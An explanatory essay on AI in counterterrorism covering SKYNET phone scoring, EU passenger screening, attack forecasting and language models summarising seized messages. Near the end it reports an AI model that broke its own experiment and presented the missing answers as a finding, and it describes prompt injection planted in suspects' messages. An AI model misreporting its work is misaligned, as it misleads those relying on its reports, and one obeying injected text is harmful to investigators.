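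The program worked from metadata, such as which masts a phone had used and when. A chart in the slides shows that the couriers travelled more than typical Pakistani phone users. According to Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet*, the program used 80 variables for each phone. Engineers had the phones of seven known couriers. They hid each phone in turn, trained the program on the other six, and checked how the hidden phone ranked against 100,000 random phones, whose users they assumed were innocent.

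They then set the threshold so that the program missed half of the couriers, the opposite of Müller's advice, and measured how many ordinary phones it flagged:

| Method | Ordinary phones flagged | Out of 55 million |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the average courier | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra training cases | 0.008% | 4,400 |

The extra cases came from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier". Engineers took the phone numbers from the reports and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns.

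Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) did the same multiplication and got 99,000 people. The lowest rate is much better than the 1 per cent in the invented example, but the base rate is also very low. If there were 100 real couriers in Pakistan, the best version of the program would find 50 of them along with 4,400 other people, a precision of about 1 per cent.

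Even that rate is unreliable, because 0.008 per cent of 100,000 test phones is eight phones, and the threshold depends on the score of one courier, the middle scorer of seven. Choosing the extra cases for their travel patterns was also partly circular, since travel was one of the main things the program measured. The extra cases made the results slightly worse on another measure in the slides, which is based on how near the top of the list the program put the hidden couriers.

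Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that Patrick Ball, a data scientist who compiles statistics on human rights abuses, considered the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of how it trained the program. Hiding each courier in turn kept the agency from making the crudest mistake, testing the program on cases it had already seen. It did not fix the problem that all seven couriers worked for the same organisation, or that nobody had checked the 100,000 supposedly innocent phones.

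The engineers ran the program on all 55 million phones and looked at the 100 with the highest scores. Six belonged to people already under NSA surveillance, compared with an expected 0.13 in a random hundred. The agency called this 46-fold improvement "hopefully indicative" of good performance in real use. But a person can be under surveillance without being a courier, or a terrorist of any kind, and the status of the other 94 is unclear from the slides.

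The program flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whom the NSA labelled a member of a terrorist group. He often travelled to conflict areas to report. Journalists who cover militants go to many of the same places as the militants' couriers, so data on movements and calls alone provides little basis for telling them apart.

Privacy International's headline links the program to deaths from American drone strikes in Pakistan, but the slides do not establish that link and describe the results as preliminary. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* notes that nobody outside the government knows what the NSA did with the results, or whether it later improved or dropped the program. It adds that the government does not seem to have treated every match as a threat.

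### Air passengers in Europe

European governments run a population search every day. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking records to a police-run passenger information unit in each member state. The records contain 19 categories of data, including names and payment details. The unit's software compares them with police and border databases (record matching) and may also compare them with criteria set in advance (pattern-based searching). Officers must check each match by hand before passing it on to the police, customs or border guard. The EU's highest court has largely ruled out self-learning software for these searches.

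The directive covers serious crime as well as terrorism, so its targets are more common among passengers than plotters alone, but they are still very rare. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, cite an estimate that a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy would wrongly flag 500,000 passengers a year in the EU. The accuracy figure is assumed because member states do not have to report their false positive or false negative rates.

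The European Commission's 2020 review of the directive gives some idea of the real numbers. Automated processing flagged 0.59 per cent of the passengers whose data the units had collected, and the units passed on 0.11 per cent after a manual check. In every million passengers, then, the software flagged about 5,900 and officers cleared about 4,800 of them, or four in five. That is nearly five times as many false alarms as the 99.9 per cent assumption implies. The police still had to look into the other 1,100, and not all of them were criminals. The figures combine name matches and pattern matches, so they can't show how well the patterns work.

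Most of the cleared passengers never learn that anyone looked at them. In April 2023, Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland to find out how many such false alarms the public would accept. About half answered questions on air travel and half on ferries. Each person read about the screening of 200 passengers, with between one and 30 false alarms and up to four criminals, and then chose between catching more criminals and protecting innocent passengers' privacy. Someone who saw ten false alarms and chose security was presumably willing to accept more than ten, while someone who chose privacy wanted fewer. The researchers estimated the acceptable number from these answers.

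People accepted about 26 false alarms per 200 passengers for air travel and 22 for ferries, or 13 and 11 per cent. Women accepted about 29 per cent more than men. The number of criminals caught in the story made no detectable difference to the answers, which is odd if people were weighing privacy against security.

The researchers suggest that Finns' high trust in the authorities may explain the result, and they wonder how well people can take account of harm to others. The study's design may also have contributed, because respondents were told about 200 passengers and the story assumed that the manual check always cleared the innocent. The estimate of 500,000 implies about 500 million EU air passengers a year. Thirteen per cent of them would be 65 million people, a number the respondents were not asked about.

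### Why more data can make it worse

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows why it can be badly wrong to assume that a person who matches many suspicious signs at once is probably guilty. Agencies often rely on this assumption when they respond to a weak search by adding data.

Suppose a system checks each person against 1,000 signs, such as having been near a certain building, and an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each one. The chance that he matches 15 particular signs is about 3 in 10³⁵. But the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000. An innocent person matches five on average, and the number of matches roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. His chance of matching 15 or more is therefore 0.0226 per cent, so the system flags about 226 people in a city of a million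 innocent people.

This also explains why searching a DNA database can be sound when searching for suspicious patterns is not. The chance that a stranger's full DNA profile matches is around one in a trillion, so a search of a million profiles would produce a false match about once in a million searches. An agency that searches a million people for suspicious patterns should expect hundreds of false matches in every search.

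If the agency doubles the number of signs to 2,000 and leaves the threshold at 15, the average innocent person matches ten and the number flagged jumps from 226 to about 83,000. Data that arrive gradually can therefore ruin a system even if nobody changes its settings. Raising the threshold from 15 to 24 brings the false alarms back below 226, so Pollanen's conclusion that failure becomes inevitable and that adjusting the threshold cannot prevent it seems too strong. However, the system then also misses any plotter who matches fewer than 24 signs. Whether that matters depends on how many signs real plotters match, which Pollanen's model does not specify and agencies have too few cases to find out.

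A further problem is that related signs add less evidence than independent ones. A man who passes a suspicious building on his way to work will pass it again tomorrow, so 200 sightings are hardly better evidence than one. Pollanen estimates that a year of daily observations may be worth only about six independent ones if a person's habits persist for a month or so. This part of the paper is approximate, and Pollanen has not tested any of it on data from a working surveillance system, because those data are mostly secret.

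### The defenders' replies

Supporters of data mining have long known about the base-rate problem, and they argue that critics attack a system nobody would build. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) made the technical case in *Information Awareness*, written during the row over Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that Congress stopped funding that year. They said critics assumed a program that treated people as unconnected, gave only yes-or-no answers and went through the data once. Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security, made similar points to the Senate about Jonas and Harper's paper. His testimony, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (Taipale, 2007), is probably the best short statement of the defence.

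#### Ranking instead of deciding

A program can rank people by score instead of declaring them guilty, and analysts can work down the list for as long as they have time. Taipale argues that any real improvement on chance, which marketers call lift, helps an agency use its staff better. He is right that ranking keeps analysts from being overwhelmed, because an agency with time for 1,000 files opens only the first 1,000.

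However, it does not make those files worth opening. The invented classifier has a lift of 90, far more than most advertisers could hope for, yet only about one in 1,100 of the people it flags is a plotter. Without any program, an analyst who picked a file at random from the pile of referrals would have a one in 100 chance of finding a plotter. People at the very top of the ranking should be more likely to be plotters than the average person flagged, but an agency can only measure how much more likely by testing the ranking on a good number of known plotters. In the SKYNET test, which is the best published evidence for ranking a population, the top 100 contained six people already under surveillance.

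#### Several independent signals

Taipale also answers the objection that there are too few attacks to learn from. The steps towards an attack, such as identity theft, buying weapons or attending a training camp, are less rare, so engineers could build a separate model for each step and combine the models.

He is right about the arithmetic if the signals are independent. If a person must fail two tests, each as good as the invented classifier, to be flagged, the program flags 405 plotters and 5,000 innocent people, and precision rises from 0.09 to 7.5 per cent. With three tests, it flags about 365 plotters and 50 innocent people, and precision reaches 88 per cent.

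But an innocent person who shows one signal is usually more likely to show the others. Someone with family in a war zone is more likely than his neighbours to travel there, send money there and phone there at odd hours. If each test after the first wrongly flags 20 per cent of the innocent people flagged so far, 20,000 innocent people are still flagged after three tests, and precision is under 2 per cent. Plotters also have to trigger all three tests to be found. The House Intelligence Committee worries about attackers who act alone and buy a knife legally, and they might not trigger any.

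Taipale's own example of a good signal is a frequent flyer number that a passenger shares with a known or suspected terrorist. This would be an excellent reason to look at somebody, but it works because the agency already has a suspect. Jonas and Harper also recommend searching for links to known suspects. They note that the FBI was looking for two of the 9/11 hijackers in August 2001, that one was listed in the San Diego phone book, and that several of the others shared addresses, a credit card or a frequent flyer number. Taipale replies that subject-based and pattern-based searches are two ends of a spectrum. That may be so, but nearly all the evidence of success is for subject-based searches.

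#### Cheap second checks

The last reply is that nobody would investigate every flag in full. A quick first check removes most people, a more careful one looks at those who remain, and each stage uses more personal data on fewer people. In the invented example, a ten-minute check that cleared 99 per cent of the innocent and kept 90 per cent of the plotters would leave about 5,400 files. Together with the full checks on those files, it would occupy about 80 analysts for a year instead of 2,500. Europe's passenger units do something similar when they clear four out of five matches by hand.

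A check that good is hard to find. Going over the same records again adds little, so the second stage needs new information, which the agency would have to collect on half a million innocent people. The check must also give a clear answer. Taipale mentions an American profile for spotting hijackers, which a federal court discussed in 1971, that was wrong about 94 per cent of the people it picked out for a search. Guards could accept that error rate because a search shows within minutes whether a passenger has a gun, but no search shows whether someone is planning an attack.

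Each stage also loses some plotters. Jensen and colleagues and Taipale propose to recover them through their links to the plotters the program finds, and Taipale cites simulations in which almost none were lost. This works for networks but does much less for finding the individuals and small groups who now make up most of MI5's cases. Jensen and colleagues described their own model as extremely simple and for illustration only, and Taipale told the Senate that real systems needed more research. A year later, the National Research Council committee reported little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the programmes already in use.

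### When the targets adapt

Criminals change their methods to get past fraud models, but those models get new examples every day. Terrorists also try to conceal their identities and activities, as the committee noted, but an agency may wait years for a new case to learn from. Taipale argues that trying to avoid detection can itself attract attention and gives plotters more chances to make mistakes. The committee added that terrorists are at a disadvantage when they are forced to give up tried methods for unproven ones. Both effects are real benefits that a program's precision doesn't measure.

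Innocent people have no reason to change their behaviour, so the false alarm rate stays the same while sensitivity falls. If sensitivity drops from 90 to 45 per cent in the population search, the agency still has half a million innocent people to look into but finds 225 plotters instead of 450. The agency may not notice for a long time, because it learns about a plotter the program missed only if he attacks or is caught another way.

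## Forecasting where and when attacks will happen

Agencies can also use software to predict where and when an attack will happen, without trying to identify the attackers. The program estimates the chance of an attack in each district or map square of a country for each week. CSIS was referring to this kind of forecasting when it claimed that AI better predicts when and where terrorists will strike.

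Forecasting attacks in a war zone is easier than scoring people. The Global Terrorism Database, a catalogue of attacks kept at the University of Maryland, lists 2,466 attacks in Iraq in 2017, 1,154 of them by Islamic State. A program can learn from that many cases, especially when one group keeps using the same routes and targets. Engineers also find out within days whether a forecast was right, which they rarely do when they score a suspect.

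A false alarm usually wastes a patrol or some hours of a surveillance aircraft's time, and nobody is put on a list. It can still harm people, because it may bring soldiers or armed aircraft to a village where no attack was coming.

### Raven Sentry

In 2019 and 2020, as American and allied troops left Afghanistan, intelligence staff at the NATO headquarters in Kabul were losing informants, aircraft and analysts. They responded by building Raven Sentry, a program that warned of insurgent attacks on district and provincial government centres. Colonel Thomas Spahr, who took part in the project, described it in a chapter of *The Weaponization of AI* (Pfaff, Deveraux and colleagues, 2025), a book from a NATO-affiliated counterterrorism centre in Ankara.

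The team started with what it already knew about insurgent attacks. Most members had served several tours, and one had helped the US Army draw up templates based on patterns that went back to the Soviet war of the 1980s. Some recent attacks matched earlier ones in place, time of year and type of weapon. The team turned these patterns into a list of warning signs, such as movement along an old infiltration route, unusual activity at a known meeting place, or shopkeepers closing a market early. Afghan colleagues pointed out signs the Americans had missed.

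The team found training cases by searching press reports for past attacks on government centres, reasoning that commercial satellites would probably have captured any attack big enough to make the news. For each attack, analysts gathered satellite images and social media posts about the surrounding area from the several weeks before it. They used only unclassified material, because the Silicon Valley engineers had no security clearances and the team wanted to share its findings with the Afghans. The images were more useful than the social media posts, which were inconsistent and imprecise. The training data left out attacks that no reporter heard about, so the program may have learned less about remote places.

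Raven Sentry monitored 17 commercial sources of geographic data, along with news and other open source information, and tracked activity in squares one kilometre across. Anything unusual in a square raised the risk, as did dry weather, temperatures above about 4°C and a moon less than 30 per cent lit, because attacks were more likely in those conditions. It usually took several anomalies together to push the risk over the warning threshold.

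Analysts turned the results into weekly reports that named the centres at higher risk and the dates to watch. One report warned of an attack on the provincial centre in Jalalabad between 1 and 12 July. The reports also included estimated death tolls, such as 41 with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 55.

The team set the program up like a cancer screening test, accepting some false positives to miss fewer attacks. Analysts treated each warning as raw reporting and checked it against classified images and intercepted communications. The warnings helped operators decide where to send surveillance aircraft and strike platforms. Spahr says the predictions were hard to understand and occasionally wrong, especially early on, and that the team had to teach new analysts not to trust them blindly.

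Raven Sentry began running full-time in October 2020 and ended with the war in August 2021. According to Spahr, its lessons contributed to later tools.

### What 70 per cent accuracy could mean

By October 2020, analysts had judged Raven Sentry to be about 70 per cent accurate. Spahr adds that in testing the program picked up signs of more than 41 insurgent attacks in five violent provinces, in most cases more than 48 hours ahead. He doesn't define accuracy, say how many warnings were not followed by an attack, or compare it with a simple rule such as "warn wherever there was an attack last month".

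An example shows why these omissions matter. Suppose insurgents attack ten of a country's 100 government centres in one week. They often return to the same places, so six of the ten are among the 20 centres they attacked last month. The table compares two simple rules with two invented programs, each of which someone could call 70 per cent accurate.

| Method | Warnings | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | Centres judged correctly |
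|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 90% |
| Warn where attacks happened last month | 20 | 6 | 14 | 30% | 82% |
| Program A | 10 | 7 | 3 | 70% | 94% |
| Program B | 34 | 7 | 27 | 21% | 70% |

Spahr's figure is compatible with either program. Program A would be a remarkable achievement. Program B catches one more attack than last month's list but raises 13 more false alarms, and it classifies fewer centres correctly than a forecaster who never issues a warning.

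A longer warning window also makes a high hit rate easier to achieve by chance. If insurgents attack a centre at random, on average once every ten days, the chance of at least one attack in any 12-day window is 1 − e^(−1.2), or 70 per cent. Someone who picked dates at random would do as well there as a program with a 70 per cent hit rate. At a centre that insurgents attack on average once every two months, the chance is only 18 per cent, so a program that was right 70 per cent of the time would be very good.

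The figure could also understate Raven Sentry's accuracy. If a warning brings a patrol and the patrol scares off the attackers, the warning counts as a false alarm. The team could have resolved much of this uncertainty by logging its warnings alongside last month's list and, during testing, withholding some of them from the operators.

### Forecasts that researchers have tested

Academic researchers publish their data and comparisons, so their results are easier to judge, although most of these results also come from violent places. An early paper, *Understanding the dynamics of terrorism events* (Ding, Ge and colleagues, 2017), reported a 96.6 per cent success rate in predicting where attacks might happen in 2015. Its predictions covered whole years, so a commander could not use them to decide which week to send a patrol.

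*Predicting non-state terrorism worldwide* (Python, Bender and colleagues, 2021) moved to weekly forecasts. The researchers divided the inhabited parts of countries that had had attacks into 26,551 squares of half a degree, about 55 kilometres across at the equator, and followed them for 795 weeks from 2002 to 2016. About 99.8 per cent of the resulting 21 million combinations of square and week contained no attack. The models used 34 features, some describing past attacks and others describing the place, such as its population density, roads and night-time lighting.

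The best models scored between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the region, on a common measure called the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that the model ranks a random square-week with an attack above a random one without, so guessing scores 0.5. A model can score highly on this measure and still have low precision when attacks are rare. Average precision, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds, was between 17 and 51 per cent in the three most affected regions (the Middle East and North Africa, South Asia, and Southeast Asia). It was between 0.2 and 2 per cent in the five regions with the fewest attacks, including North America.

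Python and colleagues compared their models with ones that used only past attacks, a comparison missing from the account of Raven Sentry. Their models did better in most regions, most clearly in the violent ones. The most important single feature was still the time since the last attack in the same square.

Krieg, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting terrorist attacks in the United States using localized news data*, objected that many of the other features, such as population density, hardly change from one week to the next, so they can show where attacks tend to happen but not when. They also showed how a regional score can make a model look better than it is. They imagined a rule that predicts an attack every day in California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington, and nowhere else. By their calculation, it scores 0.733 on the ROC measure across the country. Going by their counts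 of attacks, about 1.4 per cent of the attacks it predicts would happen.

Recent models make better use of the history of violence. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Adegoke, 2025) forecast the number of attacks per week with a neural network whose typical error was 35 per cent smaller than a linear regression's on past counts. Recent counts and their averages contributed most to the result. However, the data stop in 2016, and a forecast for a whole region of the world is too broad to help decide where to send a patrol.

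Researchers have gone further in forecasting deaths from armed conflict, a broader category than terrorism. HydraNet, a neural network described in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), predicts violence in half-degree squares up to 36 months ahead and learns only from past deaths. For fighting that involves a government, its average precision was 0.304, compared with 0.272 for VIEWS, an established academic forecasting system. A forecast of no change scored 0.13, and guessing would score about 0.005. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) also reports beating VIEWS, which tends to find the right general area but predict too much violence within it. However, the paper cautions that VIEWS was built for forecasts 36 months ahead and that a version tuned for six-month forecasts might have done much better.

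Changes in the level of violence are harder to predict than its location. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested models on predicting whether deaths in a country would rise more than 30 per cent above their recent level in the next 30 days. Deaths rose by that much in 132 of the 660 cases, which covered 22 countries. Two of the methods were large language models, which were given only the country's name and the dates. The counts below are calculated from Nemkova's published rates.

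| Method | Warnings | Rises caught, of 132 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict a rise | 660 | 132 | 20% |
| Predict a rise if violence is already rising | about 150 | about 43 | 29% |
| Regression on recent violence | about 256 | about 78 | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | about 456 | about 110 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | about 273 | about 68 | 25% |

The regression did best overall, but seven in ten of its warnings were wrong. Llama 3.3 predicted a rise in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language news coverage per violent event, including Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o never predicted a rise in Belarus, Iran, Israel or Poland, so it missed the escalation in Israel in October 2023. When Nemkova gave the language models three months of figures on violent events, their overall scores fell. Both models date from 2024, so the test is weak evidence of what current models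 could do. The results are still a reason to require any forecaster to beat a simple regression before anybody relies on it.

Some recent work that looks like forecasting actually maps past attacks. In *Spatial intensity modelling of ISIS-related attacks using random forest regression*, Abewardhana, Lakmali and Genovese (2026) modelled about 8,000 Islamic State attacks from 2012 to 2019, and their program explained 84 per cent of the variation in how heavily different places were attacked. But for each attack, the program estimated the attack total for that map square over the whole period. Attacks in the same square had the same total, and the program used their coordinates, so it could do well on test cases by repeating the totals of nearby attacks in its training data. The researchers say the method is not suitable for real-time prediction.

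### Lone attackers in peaceful countries

Forecasting worked best where organised groups attacked often. The Global Terrorism Database lists 65 attacks in the United States in 2017, and a known organisation carried out only five of them. The attackers behind the other 60 had different grievances and no shared set of routes, targets or habits for a program to learn.

Krieg and colleagues used 862 daily measures of the news about each state, such as how many articles mentioned a theme and how positive they were, to predict whether an attack would happen there on a given day between February 2015 and December 2018. Their best model scored between 0.667 and 0.685 on the ROC measure in New York, Texas, Florida and Washington. In California, which had as many attacks as New York, it did no better than guessing. The other states had too few attacks to train a useful model. The test was somewhat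 easier than real forecasting, because in some rounds the model learned from later attacks before predicting earlier ones.

A score of 0.685 is better than chance but would not be much use to the police. It corresponds roughly to flagging half of the days with attacks and a quarter of the days without them. New York had attacks on about 24 of the 1,413 days, so the model would give about 12 correct warnings and 350 false ones, each covering the entire state.

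Britain has even less data to learn from. MI5 and the police disrupted 19 late-stage plots between the start of 2020 and October 2025. Even if each plot had a definite place and week, there would be only 19 cases among about 108,000 combinations of week and local council area. A program as accurate as the hypothetical classifier for scoring people would give about 1,100 warnings, of which 17 would be right.

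The police need to know what to do with a warning, even if three or four a week seem manageable because a false alarm takes up only patrol time. Raven Sentry's analysts could point an aircraft at a particular government building and the roads leading to it, and look for fighters gathering. Someone who plans to attack passers-by with a kitchen knife may do nothing that a satellite could see. If a program predicted an attack in Leeds this week, the police would have to guard a city of 800,000 people with no idea whom to look for.

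## Language models that read, summarise and draft

When the police know whom to look for, they usually have too much to read. A warrant for one suspect's phone can bring in years of messages, and his contacts' phones can bring in far more. Large language models can read, translate and summarise this material in minutes. This is easier than scoring people or forecasting attacks, because the answer is often in the text, where an officer can check it.

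### From a question to a cited answer

A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train the model on a large amount of writing and then on feedback about its answers, so it usually continues a question with a sensible reply. But its training data contains nothing about John Harris of Leeds. If somebody asks about him without supplying the file, the right reply is that there is no information, but the model may instead invent a plausible paragraph about a man of that name, an error engineers call hallucination.

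The usual remedy is to put the file in the prompt. Ten thousand short messages come to perhaps 300,000 tokens, and the largest current models accept about a million, so one phone would fit. An agency's archive would not. For large collections, engineers use retrieval-augmented generation, which has four steps:

1. A program cuts the documents into passages and runs each through a neural network that turns it into a list of numbers, much as face search does with photographs. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they are in different languages.
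2. The program turns the analyst's question into a list of numbers too and fetches the nearest passages, perhaps 20. Many systems add an ordinary keyword search, because these lists handle phone numbers and rare names badly.
3. It pastes the passages into the prompt, each with a label, along with the question and an instruction to answer only from the passages.
4. The model writes an answer with a label after each claim, and the analyst can click on the label to open the passage.

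The program fetches 20 passages even if none is relevant, just as a face search returns its nearest faces. It also separates passages from their context, so a passage from page three of an informant's report can arrive in the prompt without the opening warning that he has lied before. Software can check that a cited passage exists and contains the quoted words. Checking whether the passage supports the claim is harder, because that depends on what both of them mean.

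### Ten thousand messages

Suppose the police arrest Harris and, with a warrant, copy 10,000 messages from his phone: 6,000 in English, 3,000 in German and 1,000 in Polish. At 200 messages an hour, an analyst would need 50 hours to read them, and she may not know German or Polish. She asks a language model who is helping Harris, what they are planning and when. A few minutes later she has a page of about 30 claims, each with a link to a message. Most of the claims are correct, but the draft has four faults.

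| In the messages | In the draft | Where the error entered |
|---|---|---|
| "Ken's got the pool stuff in his garage" | Nothing about where the chemicals are | Retrieval: the question mentioned chemicals, this message ranked 21st, and the program fetched 20 |
| "Den bringen wir um die Ecke", German slang for killing someone | "We'll take him round the corner" | Translation: the model rendered the idiom word by word |
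| Marek in Gdańsk has paid his landlord 400; Harris writes that "the 400" has arrived | Marek sent Harris £400 for the purchase | Drafting: the model joined two unrelated payments |
| "Jonas says Saturday, but Jonas makes things up" | The group plans to act on Saturday | Summarising: the writer's doubt dropped out |

A current model would very probably know this German idiom, which is in ordinary dictionaries. Like a human translator, it would have to use context to work out a code word that six friends made up last month.

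The analyst can catch two of these errors by opening the linked messages. Marek's message is plainly about his rent, and the message about Saturday contains the doubt that the draft left out. The link to the German message helps only if it opens the original and somebody in the office reads German, because the English version seems to describe a harmless errand. Ken's garage has no link. Checking citations therefore catches what a model has added much better than what it has left out.

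To check for omissions, someone has to read messages that the model did not use. If the analyst reads 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds nothing important, she can be 95 per cent sure that no more than about 1 per cent of the rest are important. The rest could still include almost a hundred messages like the one about the garage.

Longer drafts are also more likely to contain an error. If each of the 30 claims has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, 26 per cent of such drafts contain at least one false claim. The fair comparison is with work done without the model, where a tired analyst makes mistakes by the fortieth hour and the Polish messages might wait a week for a translator.

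### Agents that search unaided

In the example, the model answered once, from passages that a program gave it. An agent is a language model that can use tools repeatedly. The analyst gives it a goal, the model writes a search, software runs the search and adds the results to the prompt, and the model writes the next search. An agent working on Harris might search for "bleach", then "delivery", then "pool", and find Ken. It could then look up Ken's number in old case files and his car in the vehicle register, continuing until it had an answer or reached a limit on time or cost. One prompt can set off hundreds of searches, and whether the prompt or each search counts as a query is a legal question.

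Because an agent can search again with different words, it should miss less than a single retrieval does. But an early mistake can misdirect the rest of its search. If the agent wrongly accepts that Marek paid for the chemicals, it will go on to look into his travel, employer and contacts. The finished report may contain ten true facts about Marek even though nothing connects him to the plot, and an analyst who checks the citations will find them all correct.

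Another problem is that suspects write the material the model reads. Someone who expects a model to read his messages can include instructions for it, such as telling it to treat the whole conversation as the script of a play. Security engineers call this prompt injection. Developers train models to ignore instructions in the documents they read, but this training does not always work.

*LEGION* (2026) is a close public test of this kind of work, although its agents search computer records for a hacker. Nearly everything the agents retrieve is noise. The easiest tasks require finding a known sign of an attack. Harder ones require combining several signs, each weak on its own, from different kinds of record within a few hours. The hardest require maintaining a hypothesis across several days of records. The agents recovered much of the evidence of the attacks, but they missed relevant events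 and reported irrelevant ones, which the paper describes as especially dangerous in an investigation.

### What the agencies have announced

The CIA has been the most outspoken about adopting these tools. In September 2024 its director and the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, wrote in the *Financial Times* that both services were using generative AI, including for summarising. The present CIA director, John Ratcliffe, wants to go faster. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech." Keenan's blog post, *Benefits and Risks of CIA Moving to AI-Assisted Intelligence Analysis*, says the agency has already produced at least one intelligence report with AI assistance and plans to build assistants into its analysts' software to help draft judgements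 and test conclusions. Because the post is a commentator's account, it is weak evidence for these details.

DiMolfetta also reported the NSA's public case, which is that its analysts would save time. In September 2026, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) described the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency as reorganising to adopt AI rapidly.

In Britain, GCHQ set out its position on the ethics of AI in a paper in February 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT. One use it discussed was finding signs of child grooming in chat messages. MI5's examples from October 2025, an image with a gun in it and a buried phrase about an assassination, also involve sifting material rather than drafting judgements. None of these statements includes an error rate.

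In September 2026 the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published a more searching discussion of delegating analysis to AI, *ai and expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst who uses the pen name Martin. *ai and expertise* starts from the idea that all intelligence is delegation. Policymakers cannot be in the room while terrorists plot, so they rely on others to observe and interpret for them. On that view, an analyst who has a model read intercepted messages delegates a second time. The policymaker could never check the analyst's sources, but the analyst could, and the arrangement works only as well as she can go back and check the original messages.

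Other contributors disagree about how much should change. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) proposes a system that collects, analyses and distributes intelligence at the same time, instead of in the traditional sequence. This would be faster, but the pause before distribution is when colleagues find mistakes like the one about Saturday. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) warns that analysts may give generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. It argues that analysts can spread an illusion of understanding when they pass these hypotheses on to one another.

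### How models do on analytical work

Few published tests use terrorism cases. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) tested models on Crescent, a set of fictional intelligence reports containing a hidden plot for three simultaneous al-Qaeda attacks, on a container ship bound for Boston, an Amtrak train and the New York Stock Exchange. The models described the people and things in each report but did not piece together the story that connected them, and they failed to separate relevant reports from irrelevant ones. They mentioned a ship called the *Holland Queen* without suggesting that its cargo might be dangerous.

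Models have improved a lot since 2024, so this result is more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how a current model would do. A new test would also need new reports, because Crescent has been in use for many years and a recent model may have seen the solution during training.

*What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026) measured the ability to extract relevant facts separately from the ability to form the right hypotheses about possible terrorist activity. The separation is useful because the 2024 models were much better at extracting facts. However, the test has only ten documents and compares models with untrained people hired online. Even if the models did much better than these people, that would not show that they match a professional analyst with 10,000 messages.

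More research exists on cyber threat intelligence, the study of hackers and their methods, because security companies publish their reports. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes a model that extracted everything correctly from one paragraph of a report. Performance fell on reports of realistic length, which often contradict themselves, and the same instruction could produce different answers on different runs. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026) cites a later study in which open-source models labelled the techniques that hackers had used. Their F1 score, which combines the share of labels that were correct with the share of real cases found, was 0.22 out of a maximum of 1.

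*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on tasks based on analysts' daily work. Models had to decide which of 488 articles were relevant, search linked pages for more detail and then draft a report. The drafts were judged on analysts' criteria, such as factual accuracy and appropriate confidence, rather than by the usual automatic scores, which measure how closely a draft's wording matches a reference answer. A survey, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), calls this the most realistic evaluation it reviewed and concludes from it that good scores on structured tests do not predict good open-ended analysis. The survey also notes that the test came from a single organisation, which has not published all of its experts' criteria.

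Tests closer to the reading an intelligence officer does have only just begun to appear. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), which describes itself as the first of its kind, has 5,525 question-and-answer pairs based on 415 geopolitical and strategic reports. Its premise, in October 2026, was that nobody yet knew how reliably current models could answer such questions. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions written by linguists and literary scholars. Models that did well at one kind of interpretation did not reliably do well at others. An agency that has tested a model on summarising news therefore still needs to test it on slang, hints and sarcasm.

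#### Epoch's tests of real work

The best evidence about the newest models comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and tested the models on its own staff's work. None of that work is secret or about terrorism, but much of it resembles intelligence analysis. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, including planning research and drafting short articles. Epoch scored the models by the standard it applies to employees, where 100 per cent would mean that it could hand the task over to the model.

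Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two top-scoring models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. The models were better at clearly defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than at those requiring judgement. In one experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Its report then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. The equivalent in a terrorism case would be a draft that concluded a suspect had no contacts abroad when the search for them had failed for technical reasons.

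The following month, Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch would accept from an employee. The six included the two that lead Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so a top score there did not guarantee acceptable work.

Invented facts may be becoming a smaller part of the problem. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who had early access to Fable 5.2, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model's unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced user's impression, but it fits Epoch's results. If he is right, inventions like the payment from Marek will become rarer sooner than drafts that underplay an important fact, like the one that gives Ken's garage one line on page four.

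### How widely to use them

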